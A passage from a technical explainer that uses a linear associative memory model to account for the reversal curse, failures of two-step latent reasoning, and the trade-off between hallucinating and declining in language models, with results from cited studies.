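$$u_A^\top\,(u_B e_A^\top)\,e_B=(u_A\cdot u_B)\,(e_A\cdot e_B)\approx \pm\frac1d ,$$

compared with 1 for B when A is the query. In 1,000 dimensions the reverse score is about 0.001, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The matrix does contain the information, since multiplying it by u_B from the left gives back e_A, but the model only ever multiplies from the right.

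Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) documented this failure in language models in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings that put the description before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. When training put the name first, the model scored 50 per cent on questions in the same order and zero on reversed ones. In these reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. More wordings did not help. They cannot help in the linear memory either, because each one adds another product in the same direction.

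The researchers also tried to teach reversal by example, presenting other facts in both orders. This did not help either. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved why it fails in the linear memory. In their setting the memory learns every fact in both directions except one, which it learns only forwards. In enough dimensions, the loss on the missing direction obeys

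$$\frac{L_{\text{reverse}}(t)}{L_{\text{reverse}}(0)}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon'}$$

with high probability, where L is the training loss and ε′ can be as small as one likes if d is large enough. With ε′ = 0.01, reducing the training loss to a millionth leaves the reverse loss at no less than 87 per cent of its starting value. In the simplest case, where each embedding lies along its own coordinate axis, the two directions of a fact occupy different entries of W, and training on one leaves the other alone. A 24-layer transformer behaved in the same way. After learning 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in one, it did no better than guessing on the missing directions.

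Forcing W to be symmetric would make every fact work both ways, including those with no valid reverse. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that learns "John is tall" should not learn "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success by the inverse relation. From "Tom is the parent of John", a model should infer "John is the child of Tom", not "John is the parent of Tom".

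### When reversal works

The direct remedy is to store a second pair, with B as the query and A as the answer. A model can learn both pairs from ordinary text that states a fact in both orders, but rare facts may appear in only one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this is why the failure persists after training on trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order, which greatly improved recall in the reverse direction.

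Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Filling in a blank at the start of a sentence makes the subject the answer and the rest of the sentence the query. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such methods work only if the model must predict the subject. Their analysis of the models' internal vectors suggested that the two directions are stored as separate entries, as they would have to be in the linear memory, and not as one fact readable from both ends.

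Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a case in which reverse recall can succeed even though the linear memory model predicts that it will fail. They added training statements that map an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can produce reverse recall if the memory matrix is a product of two trained matrices, like the value and output matrices of an attention head.

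A simplified case with one couple and no relation vectors shows the reason. Let the columns stand for the queries Alice and Bob, and the rows for the answers Alice and Bob. The identity statements and the forward fact require three of the entries to be large, say 1, and leave the reverse entry z free:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & z\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent on W itself tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, so z stays at zero. If it trains two factors of W instead, it tends towards the smallest sum of singular values. That sum is 2.24 for z = 0 and 2 for z = 1, so training also stores the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the sum is 1 + |z| and z stays at zero. The full proof covers any number of couples but assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband".

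The method is less reliable in practice. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. When trained on forward facts alone, the model gave almost no correct reverse answers. Adding the plain identity statements did not help, but adding sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised accuracy to about 50 per cent. Unlike the plain version, this sentence uses the reverse relation and has Alice as its answer, so it comes fairly close to training the missing direction. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers and 10 per cent when they were three tokens long.

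Current models do much better on reversed questions about real facts. Berglund and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 on 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs for which it had named the parent when given the celebrity. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of cases, even with ten attempts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. These facts come from Wikipedia, and other pages may state them in the opposite order, so the smaller gap does not show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

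Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they came with four possible answers. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models associate the two entities in both directions, but one-way storage could produce the same result. A model that sees four bands can recall where each first played and choose the one that matches, using only the forward facts. Berglund and colleagues found that models also reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt and needn't be recalled.

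### Two lookups in a row

"What is the capital of the country where Dante was born?" requires two stored facts, one retrieved by the query e₁ (Dante's country of birth) and the other by e₂ (Italy's capital). A single multiplication by W cannot retrieve "Italy" with e₁ and then use it to form e₂. If the vector for the whole question resembles e₁, the memory returns "Italy".

A second multiplication does not help by itself. The first returns approximately u_Italy, the answer embedding for Italy, and multiplying by W again gives Rome a score of

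$$u_{\text{Rome}}^\top W\,u_{\text{Italy}}\approx e_2\cdot u_{\text{Italy}} .$$

The second fact is stored under e₂, so the score depends on how similar Italy's answer vector is to its query vector. If the two vectors are random and independent, they hardly overlap. Something has to convert the answer into a query and attach "capital of" to it. Writing down the intermediate answer does this by making it a new input token, as in the chains of facts described earlier.

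Zhu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a one-layer transformer. The model can learn almost perfectly that A leads to B and that B leads to C, yet still assign C no more than chance probability when asked directly where A leads.

A deeper model could do the conversion internally. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether this conversion is what models lack. They asked two-step questions whose intermediate answer had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped one, which runs the same layers twice, both answered almost none of them correctly. They then built looped models that pass the intermediate answer to the second round as a token embedding. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer.

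This supports the linear account, but the conversion is not enough under ordinary language-model training. When these models had to predict every token, their accuracy on the same questions rose and then declined. They still recalled each fact separately, and the decline came from the second step.

Larger pretrained models show a similar weakness with new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models combined two invented facts with high accuracy when they could write out their reasoning, but failed when they had to answer immediately. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. One possible explanation for the failures is that the model has to look up the second fact in a later layer than the first, and fine-tuning may not store a copy of the fact in a late enough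 layer.

For facts from pretraining, how well models answer two-step questions depends on the kind of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and final answer might have occurred together in the training text, since a model could answer those with a single lookup. The best models combined the two facts in about 80 per cent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year. A linear memory would produce this gap only if the vector recalled for a country were more similar to the vector used to look up that country than the corresponding vectors are for a year, but the experiment did not measure these similarities.

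The second step can fail even when the model doesn't have to recall any facts from its weights. Allen-Zhu (2026), a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series that includes the biography experiments, tested models on prompts that contained all the facts they needed. Three statements gave people's birth years, and three more were of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of this advantage. Missing or badly stored facts cannot explain these errors.

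The strongest models have since become much better at answering without written steps. On two-step questions, such as which chemical element has the atomic number equal to a person's age at death, GPT-4 gets about 10 per cent right and Gemini 3 Pro about 60 per cent. With three steps, Gemini 3 Pro still gets 34 per cent. Its performance depends partly on filler. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raises its two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent, although the numbers give no information about the intermediate answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Linear memory does not account for what these models have learned to do between the question and the answer.

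### Subjects that are not in the memory

The softmax always returns probabilities that add up to one, even for a subject that does not exist. The query determines how probable each answer is. If W started at zero and the new query is orthogonal to all the stored ones, every score is zero and all N answers are equally probable, so with 100 answers each gets 1 per cent. This flat distribution shows that the memory has nothing stored for that query.

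If the new query overlaps by ρ with one stored query whose margin is Δ, it inherits that fact's answer with a margin of ρΔ. The probability of this false answer is

$$\frac{e^{\rho\Delta}}{e^{\rho\Delta}+N-1}.$$

The following values are for 100 answers. A margin of 6.8 is the best one for data with 10 per cent label noise, and clean data eventually produce larger ones:

| Overlap with the stored query | False answer, margin 6.8 | False answer, margin 12 |
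|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 98% |

An unknown name that resembles a well-known one can therefore get a confident false answer, and the better the memory has learned the known fact, the more confident that answer is. Overlap also causes false answers after fine-tuning on new facts, but here the stored facts are intact.

Suppose we add "I don't know" as another possible answer. Training it on examples of unknown subjects would not be enough, because those examples change the scores only for queries that overlap with them. A new orthogonal query would still give every answer a score of zero. "I don't know" needs a constant bonus, which a stored fact has to beat. With 100 other answers and a bonus of 7, the memory responds as follows:

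| Query | Declines | Gives the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact, margin 12 | under 1% | 99% |
| Known fact, margin 6.8 | 54% | 41% |
| Unknown subject, overlap of 0.7 with a fact of margin 12 | 21% | 77%, falsely |
| Unknown subject, no overlap | 92% | – |

A single bonus thus causes two kinds of error. It suppresses correct answers about less well-learned facts, and it lets through false answers about subjects that resemble familiar ones. Raising the bonus increases the first kind of error and reduces the second.

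Language models show the same trade-off. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe entities and sorted the responses into correct, false and declined. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of the entities correctly, but Llama described only 30 per cent falsely, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma, because it declined far more often. Among stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which the benchmark's creators consider too many for a useful model.

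*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found an even sharper split between models when it asked them for biographies of little-known people. Some often replied that they did not know the person, while others always produced a confident biography.

Invented subjects are a stricter test, because any substantive answer is wrong. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models gave false answers to 33.4 per cent of questions about what a made-up concept means, but to only 16.2 per cent of questions about whether it exists. So for some concepts, a model did not recognise the term when asked whether it existed, but still explained it when asked what it meant. The rate of false answers ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. Models that declined more often on made-up concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, which is what we would expect if the models differed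 mainly in the size of the bonus.

A model could also decline without a bonus, by computing whether it recognises the subject and using the result to decide whether to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined a direction in a model's internal vectors that earlier work had associated with unknown entities. Adding this direction while the model read questions about 400 entities it did not know raised the number of questions it declined from 132 to 316. The effect appeared for all four types of entity, including songs and films. A simple search for refusal phrases had counted 369, so the size of the effect depends partly on the scoring.

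The experiment shows that the direction can make the model decline, but not that the model normally relies on it, just as a successful edit does not show where a fact was stored. Another reason for caution is that, without intervention, the model declined only a third of the questions about entities it supposedly represented as unknown.
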